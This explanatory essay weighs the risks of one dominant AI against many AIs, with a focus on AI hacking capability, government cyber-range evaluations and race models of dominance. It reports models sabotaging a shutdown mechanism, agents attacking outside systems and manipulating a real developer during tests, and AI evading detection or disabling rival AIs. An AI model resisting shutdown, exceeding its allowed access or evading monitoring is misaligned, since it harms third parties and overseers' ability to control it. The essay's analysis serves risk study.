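# One Powerful AI or Many, and Whether Security Can Withstand Automated Hacking

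## What counts as one AI or many, and how hacking works

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to worry more about a single AI system far more capable than all the rest or about many less capable systems that different people run for different purposes. The comparison depends partly on the attackers, including how many AI systems there are, how capable they are and what they aim at. It also depends on the target, because an attacker's ability is of little use against a system it cannot enter. Hacking, which means gaining access to computers without permission, depends on both. It is one way that either a single system or many could extend their reach, and security researchers have measured it for years.

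Analysts of attack and defence have usually studied one attacker against one defender. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that this approach fits poorly when many actors hold power, with different incentives and levels of skill.

### Two scenarios and a test for counting

In the single-AI scenario, one AI system, or one tightly unified group of copies, is far more capable than all others. In the many-AI scenario, many AI systems of comparable capability act under different owners or with different aims. Researchers often call these scenarios unipolar and multipolar. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the terms for outcomes in which either one superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) shapes the future or several do so through cooperation or conflict. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*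 (2022), defines the multipolar case more strictly: the systems must have different goals, each must hold only part of the power in the world, and none may be able to destroy or control another.

An AI system could be far more capable than its competitors and still control nothing beyond the machines it runs on. Defining the scenarios by capability therefore leaves open whether the leading system ever uses its lead to gain power, which depends partly on what it can break into.

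The number of separate AIs matters because arguments about safety depend on it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose, for illustration, that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that the winner shares those values. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will share them, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge this safer, as long as the systems do not fall into lasting conflict. Their reasoning assumes that each system's values are independent of the others'. A thousand copies of one model are likely to have similar values, so they may offer much less protection than their number suggests.

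Whether those thousand copies count as one AI depends partly on their goals. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. All eighteen run on the same weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, but their goals can still differ because a goal can refer to the system that holds it. If each copy aims only for the user to get help, the copies are interchangeable, and shutting one down leaves the others no worse off. But they are potential rivals if each aims to be the one that helps.

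There is a little evidence on how current models behave here. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt included a sentence saying that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, but the effect of one added sentence is weak support for that conclusion. Another small change of wording, from "yourself" to "the machine", made o3 less resistant. Neither result shows how copies would treat one another during a real task.

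A second hard case is one model that serves rivals. Two competing banks might rent the same model from the same developer, give it opposite instructions and keep its memories separate. This is one AI if we count by weights, but two if we count by goals. *The Pando Problem* is named after an aspen grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks on one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest single organism on Earth. The essay argues that game theory gives different answers depending on who counts as a player. Its example is fencing against yourself with a toothpick in each hand, where it is hard to produce a real fight because the same brain controls both sides. Similar AI systems might likewise coordinate without communicating if each can predict the other from its own inclinations.

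The banks' two systems also share the weaknesses of the model they are built on. Correlated failure means that several systems fail together from a common cause, such as the same model or the same training. This does not make them one actor, because both banks could suffer the same breakdown on the same morning while their systems were still working against each other.

In the third case, one coordinator directs several different models. The assistant in Arbel and colleagues' story consults another company's model and works with a cluster of cheap open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and alter. Counting by manufacturer gives several AIs. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical study of how populations of AI agents grow, counts a controller and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system, regardless of how many machines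 or processes they occupy. By that rule, even a deployment as large as OpenAI's recent run of about 10,000 simultaneous agents on one mathematical problem could be a single unit.

Based on these cases, a workable test is to count systems as one when they share aims and act together. Arbel and colleagues support the emphasis on aims with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, the law has to treat them as two people, because punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are content whenever either gets her way, punishing one achieves nothing, so the law has to treat them as one. Joint action matters as well, because copies that had all learned the same bad aim but had no way to find or help each other would be a different problem from a coordinated group.

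The test doesn't sharply separate one AI from many. Kaj Sotala, writing as xuenay (2016), distinguished several AIs with shared goals from several with differing goals, but doubted that anyone could cleanly separate a closely cooperating group from one AI with many parts. He thought the difference might be one of degree. Goals are also hard to observe, since two systems can behave alike while pursuing different ones. The count can also change during an incident, as it did when OpenAI agents used a message board to coordinate attacks on outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

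### Three sources of harm

Harm may be intended or unintended whether it involves one AI system or many. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts crises that involve AI and hacking along separate axes, including how concentrated the capability is, whether some actor aims at the outcome, and whether a human must approve the decisive action. Any combination is possible, including a single AI that a criminal directs and many AIs that nobody directs.

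The first source of harm is a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "misalignment" only for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, though they interpret "knowingly" very broadly. The second source is misuse, where the AI does what its user asks but the user is the adversary, such as a hacker who wants help attacking critical infrastructure.

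The third category is accidents, which Shah and colleagues divide into mistakes and structural risks. In a mistake, the AI does not know that its output will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. These risks matter more in the many-AI scenario because they require several parties, whereas a single AI can make a mistake on its own.

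The same incident could result from misuse, a mistake or misalignment. In the household story, the assistants improve the connection by routing it through nearby networks, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. A criminal may have set one of the AIs to recruit home networks, one AI may have wrongly assumed that the networks were open to the public, or some of the AIs may have been pursuing a goal that nobody gave them. The intrusion looks much the same from outside in each case, but the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues would counter misuse by restricting who can reach dangerous capabilities. They would counter misalignment by improving training and oversight, and by treating the AI as an untrusted insider. Ordinary testing does much to prevent mistakes, which they expect to cause severe harm much less often than the other two. They set structural risks aside because a developer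 can do little about them alone.

Misalignment and misuse can overlap, as when a misaligned AI recruits a criminal to help copy its parameters out of the developer's computers. But an AI that reliably does what people want is also a better tool for people who want to do damage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they do not think this trade-off is unavoidable in principle.

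### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what the system's designers meant to prevent. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) starts from a published framework of nine dates in a vulnerability's life. The first is the day the flaw enters the software, and the last is the day an organisation applies the fix.

Usually a programmer introduces the flaw by accident. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020), a study of code packages that programmers share, rates the threat at this stage as low, because nobody knows that the flaw exists. (Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification, tries to stop matters here.)

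*To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) lists the likely finders of a flaw: the vendor's own security staff, outside researchers who report flaws through reward programmes, criminal gangs and states. A researcher normally tells the vendor, while an attacker has good reason to keep the flaw secret. This is one reason the true date of discovery often stays unknown.

To use the flaw, the finder needs an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of it. Defenders build exploits too. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated methods for finding vulnerabilities, describes a reproducible exploit as the way to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Householder and colleagues, whose results Bonhomme and Dulaunoy review, found public exploit code for only 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued vulnerabilities, about four percent. The median time to publication was 2 days, but a minority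 of exploits came so late that the mean was 91 days.

An exploit often gives the attacker only limited access to one machine. To reach valuable data or controls, the attacker then gains more rights on that machine, collects login details and moves to other machines. A single flaw is seldom enough for this, and defenders may notice the intruder at any stage.

Meanwhile, once the vendor knows of the flaw, it writes a patch, which changes the software to remove the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before a fix is available. An N-day is one that is already public or fixed but still open on systems whose owners have not updated them. These definitions overlap when a flaw becomes public before any patch exists. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, calls such a flaw a zero-day until the patch comes out and an N-day after that.

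A patch doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020) divides the process of finding and fixing a vulnerability into three periods: from the start of discovery to the first announcement, the time it takes to develop the patch, and the time it takes to update the systems in use. In the third period, an organisation's staff must learn that the patch exists, scan for affected machines, decide which are urgent, test the patch, deploy it and check that it worked.

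How long each stage lasts is hard to establish, because software records rarely date the introduction of a flaw and organisations do not publish when they install fixes. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a dated patch for only 15.7 percent. They distinguish published exploits from observed attacks, because a published exploit shows only that an attack is possible. In their first measurement, a faulty collection program confused the two, and this error produced 40 percent of the exploitation dates. After they excluded unreliable dates, 59 vulnerabilities had evidence of a patch after evidence of exploitation, with a median gap of 7.6 days. That figure is only a rough guide to how long attackers could exploit a flaw before a patch was available, because most of the exploitation dates record when a catalogue listed the vulnerability,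 and patch evidence can lag too.

Older work that could observe attacks better suggests that attackers exploit flaws for much longer before disclosure. Bilge and Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Eighteen cases is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because attackers have reason to use a flaw sparingly while it is secret, and anyone can try to exploit it once it is public.

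Skilled labour limited the speed of most of these steps. Finding a flaw in a finished program often meant reverse engineering, working out how the program functions without its original source code. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) describes this as laborious manual work until specialised tools let more people do it. Building a reliable exploit also took scarce expertise, which raised its price. Zerodium, an American company that bought zero-day exploits from researchers between 2015 and 2025, advertised prices from $5,000 to $1.5 million. Widening access required an operator who could interpret an unfamiliar network, and writing a patch required a developer who understood the code.

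Attackers therefore often had to do their research months before an operation, and defenders came to assume they would have time to update after a flaw became known. Schneier and colleagues expect AI to turn this rare expertise into a commodity, which would remove the need for such early research and make the defenders' assumption unsafe. Installing patches never depended as much on expertise. It takes staff time, testing and access to the machines, so finding flaws faster does not by itself speed up installation.

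## Why one highly capable AI could be more dangerous than many weaker ones

Some harmful tasks may require a level of skill that weaker AIs lack, no matter how many of them there are. If one AI reaches that level well before the rest, it may have no equal for a time. If it then made a serious mistake or pursued a harmful goal, it could do great damage because nothing else would be strong enough to stop it.

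The argument owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Such a lead requires far more than being the most capable system, so evidence that one system is more skilled than the others supports only the first part of the argument.

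### When number can replace skill

A long attack is a chain of steps that must all succeed. Suppose it has 32 steps and a system completes each one with 90 percent reliability, independently of the others. The whole attack then succeeds 3.4 percent of the time. At 95 percent reliability per step it succeeds 19 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 72 percent of the time, about 21 times as often as at 90 percent.

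Repetition can make up for this. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 3.4 percent, about 20 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 37 attempts match a single attempt by the system with 99 percent reliability. But if the system cannot do one of the steps at all, p is zero and more attempts do not help.

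The formula assumes that attempts fail independently. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the twentieth copy adds less than the second. A group of different models does better if one can complete a step that another can't and they can pass work to each other.

The 3.4 percent figure also assumes that a failed step ends the attempt. If the attacker notices the failure and gets one more independent try at each step, its reliability per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and its chance of finishing rises from 3.4 to 72 percent. Part of what looks like hacking skill is therefore the ability to notice and recover from errors.

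Some evidence suggests that separate attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt in this kind of work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared ways of spending a fixed amount of computing power. Splitting the budget across several attempts helped most on medical and academic questions that a model answers from knowledge and reasoning alone. It helped least on tasks such as software engineering, where each action changes the environment the model is working in, as also happens in a network intrusion.

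Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has probability d of leading the defender to shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds or is shut out, its chance of success is p / (p + (1 − p)d). The table applies this formula to the 32-step attack.

| Reliability per step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts for at least an even chance, with no detection | Chance of ever succeeding if 10% of failures end the campaign | Chance of ever succeeding if 50% of failures end the campaign |
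|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 20 | 26% | 7% |
| 95% | 19% | 4 | 71% | 32% |
| 99% | 72% | 1 | 96% | 84% |

Even if the target detects only ten percent of attempts, the weakest attacker never reaches a 50 percent chance of success. Making many attempts is therefore a poor substitute for skill against a single alert target, such as the control system of a particular power grid. It works much better against many targets that do not warn one another. A criminal who will take money from any of 20 companies can try each one once and needs only one attempt to succeed.

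The operators of a highly capable AI can run many copies of it, and so can the AI itself if it gains control of enough computers. A single highly capable AI could therefore outnumber weaker systems as well as being more skilled, whereas copying a weak system adds attempts without adding skill.

### A measured 32-step attack

AISI has tested models on an attack of this length. Its simulation, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The AI starts with access to the network but no login details. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal passwords or other credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It allows each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads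 and writes.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten in the first published results, but three of ten in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten. The newer version was also the first model to solve "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial equipment, finishing three of ten attempts.

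If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing three attempts in ten would correspond to about 96 percent reliability per step, and finishing six in ten to about 98 percent. The results for Opus 4.6 hint that a few steps are much harder than the rest. It completed an average of 16 steps, and if the steps were equally hard, it would have finished about one attempt in five, yet it finished none of its ten. That would happen by chance about nine percent of the time, and some attempts may have run out of tokens. Extra attempts help least when a few steps are much harder than the others.

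The cause of a model's failure can be hard to identify. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that this result does not show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

AISI put the price of a full-length run at roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which made less progress than GLM-5.2. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker on a budget could buy about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those extra runs are worth buying if the cheaper model fails through bad luck, but not if the attack includes a step it cannot do.

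The simulation is easier than a well-run company network. It has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and an AI is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, and its designers built in a route to the goal. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered. In the table's terms, AISI measured the chance that one attempt succeeds but did not measure detection.

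AISI then built a simulation called "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted route for attackers. It has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models were told only to gain administrative control of the research domain. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

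Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet it had achieved the best result so far on the 32-step attack, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

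This is the best evidence so far that some tasks require a minimum level of skill. If GPT-5.6 Sol had merely been less reliable, it would probably have succeeded occasionally. More attempts, a larger budget or better supporting software might still have produced a success. But an attacker choosing between a thousand copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and a dozen copies of GPT-6.2 Astra would have good reason to choose the dozen. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

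Zero Energy also leaves out a lot. Help Net Security lists AISI's own reservations, including that the testers disabled the models' safeguards, no security team responded to the intrusion, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, whereas most organisations now rely on the cloud. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

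### The polarity problem

A more skilled AI gains a decisive advantage only if it can act on its lead before others catch up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely a single AI is to end up dominant if at least one strategic, power-seeking AI with general abilities exists.

Their basic model treats this as a race. The first AI wants to disable any rival that might later interfere with its plans. It needs an attack time, A, to plan and carry out an attack. A second AI starts later by a lag, L, and needs a defence time, D, to protect itself. Both first go through a start-up period of the same length, T. The earliest possible attack comes at T + A and the earliest possible defence at L + T + D. The start-up period appears on both sides and cancels out, so the first AI wins whenever

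A < L + D.

Because the defender starts later, it loses even if it can prepare a defence as fast as the attacker can prepare an attack. The attacker wins if this lag alone is longer than the time needed to prepare an attack, or if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that both conditions are fairly likely.

In two numerical examples, each with some uncertainty around the averages, defence takes an average of 3 units of time. With an average lag of 60 units and an attack time of 6, a single dominant AI is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the probability falls to about 0.3 percent. In another example, an expected lag of months, with attack and defence each expected to take days, gives a probability of at least 92 percent. These figures illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts, because nobody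 has measured the inputs.

The first AI might also decide not to attack. In a fuller version of the model, each AI weighs what it would gain by winning against what it would lose by failing. The risk of retaliation or of losing trade with a surviving rival makes an attack less attractive. Doubt about being first has the same effect, because an AI that may be behind has more reason to defend itself. To end up alone, the first AI must defeat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a single winner to become less likely as the number of AIs grows.

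The model's weak point is its definition of an attack as something that permanently removes the power of any actor with no defence ready. It is unclear whether any AI will be able to do that to a rival. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over one simulated research network, but to remove a rival AI for good, an attacker would also have to reach its backups and deal with the people who could restart it on other machines. A real attack could therefore take far longer than an intrusion, and if it takes long enough, the same inequality predicts that several AIs survive.

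### Whether any lead lasts

Sceptics can point out that capability has spread quickly and that no lead has lasted so far. Hacking tests partly support this. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview in April 2026, no other model had finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack. GPT-5.5 finished it within about a month, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Between February and the summer of 2026, the best result on the simulation passed from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to its Mythos Preview, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models followed a few months behind.

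This is a short record from one test. With ten attempts each, the gap between two and three completions is too small to show which model was better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models and leaves tests of other developers' models for later, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had a lead on Zero Energy.

A short lead can still matter, because in the race model the lag counts only in relation to the attack time. A month is a short lead for a company selling software, but it is nearly fifty times as long as the median Zero Energy run. A month would be ample if an intrusion of that kind were enough to disable a rival, but useless if disabling one took a year. The record of turnover is therefore strong evidence against a slow route to dominance and much weaker evidence against a fast one.

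The same lag can also mean a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and it later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. A developer four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 71 percent as long as the leader can at the slower rate, but only about 55 percent as long at the faster rate. Sudden jumps in ability would widen the gap further, and the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy looks like one.

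Past turnover also happened while developers were competing by releasing better models. The first AI that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe would use its lead to try to stop the next one from appearing, which no leading AI did in that period. Past turnover is therefore a reason to expect developers to keep catching up with one another, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if an AI actively tried to prevent this.

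### When the leading AI faces no equal

An AI with no equal could still face people who want to stop it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave this out of their model, but they note that humans might decide not to build such systems or find ways to detect and disable dangerous ones. They regard the second possibility as an open question.

Detecting an intruder takes less skill than being one, and some evidence suggests that hiding is a separate ability from breaking in. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports almost no difference between the two models in evading detection, with scores of 52 and 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets. Haigh likewise noted that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model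 could evade a capable security team. If later models follow the same pattern, ordinary monitoring could remain a check on an AI that is much better at hacking than its overseers.

Monitoring works only if the overseers have set up their own controls correctly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The security company SpecterOps helped with the design, and the NCSC helped review the network's defences. Even so, the models exploited an error in the router settings to make their connections appear to come from inside the network, which let them reach protected services directly. The mistake was harmless in a test with no internet connection, but in the single-AI scenario, people would have to find such mistakes in their own controls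 without help from any other AI as capable as the one they were trying to contain.

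## Why many AIs could be more dangerous than one

The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go wrong. This matters a great deal if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but much less if many AIs would have to fail together. Several AIs can also cause harm through how they interact, even if each does what its user wants.

### Ten AIs compared with one

If each of n AIs fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is also the formula for an attacker's chance of at least one success in n attempts.

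Suppose that any AI has a 10 percent chance of failing, independent of the others. If a single AI is in sole control, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If there are ten AIs and any one failure can cause the catastrophe, the risk is 65 percent. It falls to 26 percent if two must fail together, 7 percent if three must, and 0.16 percent if at least half must. With these numbers, ten AIs are more dangerous than one if one or two failures are enough, and safer if it takes three or more.

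One failure might be enough to cause a disaster if an AI helped somebody release an engineered pathogen, because a disease can spread without further help. If ten AIs each managed the hospitals of one region, and the other regions could take in patients when one region's AI broke down, it would take many failures to cause a disaster. Hacking can be either kind of risk. An intruder who gets into one company usually harms that company and its customers, but one who gets into a supplier whose software runs on thousands of networks may need only that one break-in to cause widespread harm.

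In the example, each of the ten AIs is as likely to fail as the single AI. Weaker AIs may be easier to test and control, so they could be less likely to fail. But if one failure is enough to cause the catastrophe, each AI's chance of failing would have to be about 1 percent to bring the total risk down to 10 percent. Weaker AIs may also lack the skill to cause the catastrophe.

### Correlated failure

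The figures of 65 and 0.16 percent assume that the AIs fail independently. If all ten always fail together, they behave like one AI, and the risk is 10 percent however many failures the catastrophe requires. Real systems probably fall between these extremes. In the table, each AI's total chance of failing stays at 10 percent, but part of it can come from a shared fault that makes all ten fail.

| Chance of a shared fault | Risk if one failure is enough | Risk if five must fail together |
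|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 62% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 45% | 5.0% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 10% | 10% |

If one AI's failure is enough to cause harm, a shared fault makes the ten AIs safer, because the same number of failures happens in fewer incidents. If five must fail, a shared fault makes them more dangerous, and even a 1 percent chance of such a fault raises the risk about sevenfold.

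AI agents are likely to share security weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on them all. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few developers can afford to train the most advanced ones. Even models from different developers learn from overlapping data, and some learn from text that other models wrote. However, the report notes that newer developers have built competitive models more cheaply, which could increase variety.

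Failures can also spread from one agent to another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions among up to a million agents through their usual exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, for instance, the instructions would reach a million agents in 20 steps.

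People may not notice a correlated failure. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that it can look just like real agreement. If five agents built on one model review a piece of software and all miss the same flaw, their operator sees five confident approvals and no warning, although the last four reviews added almost nothing to the first.

Hammond and colleagues recommend using a wider variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that behave alike. Variety is clearly useful when an incident requires several AIs to fail together. When one failure is enough, variety leads to more incidents according to the table, because the same number of failures is spread over more of them. Variety would then help only if it also made the individual systems less likely to fail.

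### Unsanctioned actions during tests in 2026

Hacking tests provide some evidence of how often AI agents go beyond what people have allowed. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two independent testing organisations had found new cases from July in which the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to compromise outside systems during tests, and sometimes succeeded. These cases added to a growing number of similar disclosures, including the attack on Hugging Face.

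One of the two organisations was UK AISI, which ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It was not aware of any real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

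Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but that rate is not a good estimate for ordinary use, such as editing office spreadsheets, because the conditions were very different. The agents' task was to break into something. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that they could measure the models' underlying ability. They had also given the agents live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. UK AISI considers this omission a possible cause of the incident.

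Even if the rate in ordinary use were far lower, there could still be many incidents, because people run these models far more than 122 times. If one run in 100,000 went wrong in this way, a million runs would produce about ten incidents. The incidents would probably not be independent, because most of the actions in the test came from one model, and everyone who uses that model is exposed to the same tendency. The test provides little evidence on whether one such incident could lead to a catastrophe.

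### Whether every project is another gamble

The formula for the chance of at least one failure also appears in a debate about how many developers should build the most advanced AI. Some proposals would merge Western efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at most intellectual tasks. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concluded that such a merger would probably do more harm than good, but called the question very uncertain.

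Critics of that conclusion argue that each additional project adds risk. They compare building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some aligned systems and some misaligned ones. The more projects there are, the higher the chance that at least one draws a misaligned system. If that chance is 10 percent per draw, the total risk is 19 percent with two projects and 47 percent with six. If the projects also race one another and neglect safety, the chance per draw rises. At 15 percent per draw, the total risk with six projects is 62 percent.

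The argument assumes that one misaligned AI does more damage than aligned ones can prevent. Its supporters believe that destroying is easier than protecting, because people are easy to kill, threats against a few of them might be enough to gain power, and an engineered pandemic currently looks easier to start than to stop. On this view, an aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one provides little protection. It would be better to have one carefully controlled project that inspects each AI before building another and uses any aligned ones to improve the odds that the next one is aligned.

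The same reasoning applies to theft. Suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the thief might have to divide their effort and have only a 33 percent chance against each, but the chance of stealing at least one model would rise to 70 percent. Forethought agrees that a single project would have fewer systems to protect, and more money and government help to do it. But a single project would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and begin before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore reached no firm view on whether a merger would make theft less likely.

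One reply to the gamble argument is that one project's success can help everyone. A responsible developer might find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce evidence of danger strong enough to make the others change course. If each of five projects had an independent 40 percent chance of finding such a method, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one would find it. But the other projects must also adopt the method in time, and sharing it could mean giving trade secrets to competitors.

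Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor and less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Forethought fears this would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely. Rules could require the project to share access and accept outside checks, but a project with that much power might later ignore them. The urn leaves out this danger because an AI that faithfully obeys a small group counts as a good ball.

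A single project would also face weaker scrutiny. Forethought expects fewer outsiders to have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as secretly training an AI to be loyal to one person. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that calls for more attention to decentralised development, argues that technical faults would also get less scrutiny, because one organisation would spend less on trying to break its own systems than many would together, and because users of released models often find problems that internal testing missed.

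A lone project may be more likely to fail than any one of several projects, because it faces weaker scrutiny. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe and each of six projects has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, a lone project would be more dangerous than the six only if its own chance of failing were above about 47 percent. It would be more dangerous than two such projects if its chance were above 19 percent. Scrutiny is therefore a much stronger argument for having a second project than for having a sixth. Projects that use similar training methods don't fail fully independently, which lowers both thresholds.

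### Harm without a misaligned AI

The urn argument covers only misaligned AIs, but a group of AIs can cause harm even when each one serves its user faithfully. Hammond and colleagues divide such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete or check one another.

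Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. On a simulated road, the pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 trials, compared with two of 40 for two copies without this training. Each trained copy followed its own rules, but the rules conflicted. Variety can therefore cause miscoordination even though it reduces correlated failure.

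As an example of conflict, the report describes a study in which 15 language models managed shared resources, such as the fish in a lake. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they all took too much. Even the most advanced models avoided collapse only 54 percent of the time. In another study, AI agents directed eight simulated countries, and all five models tested showed some tendency to escalate, even from a neutral start.

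These experiments used models that are now old, and simple simulations are a poor guide to how often such failures would occur. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AIs get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict. An agent that is better at pursuing its user's interests may also be better at exploiting other people. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, leaving everyone else without a table.

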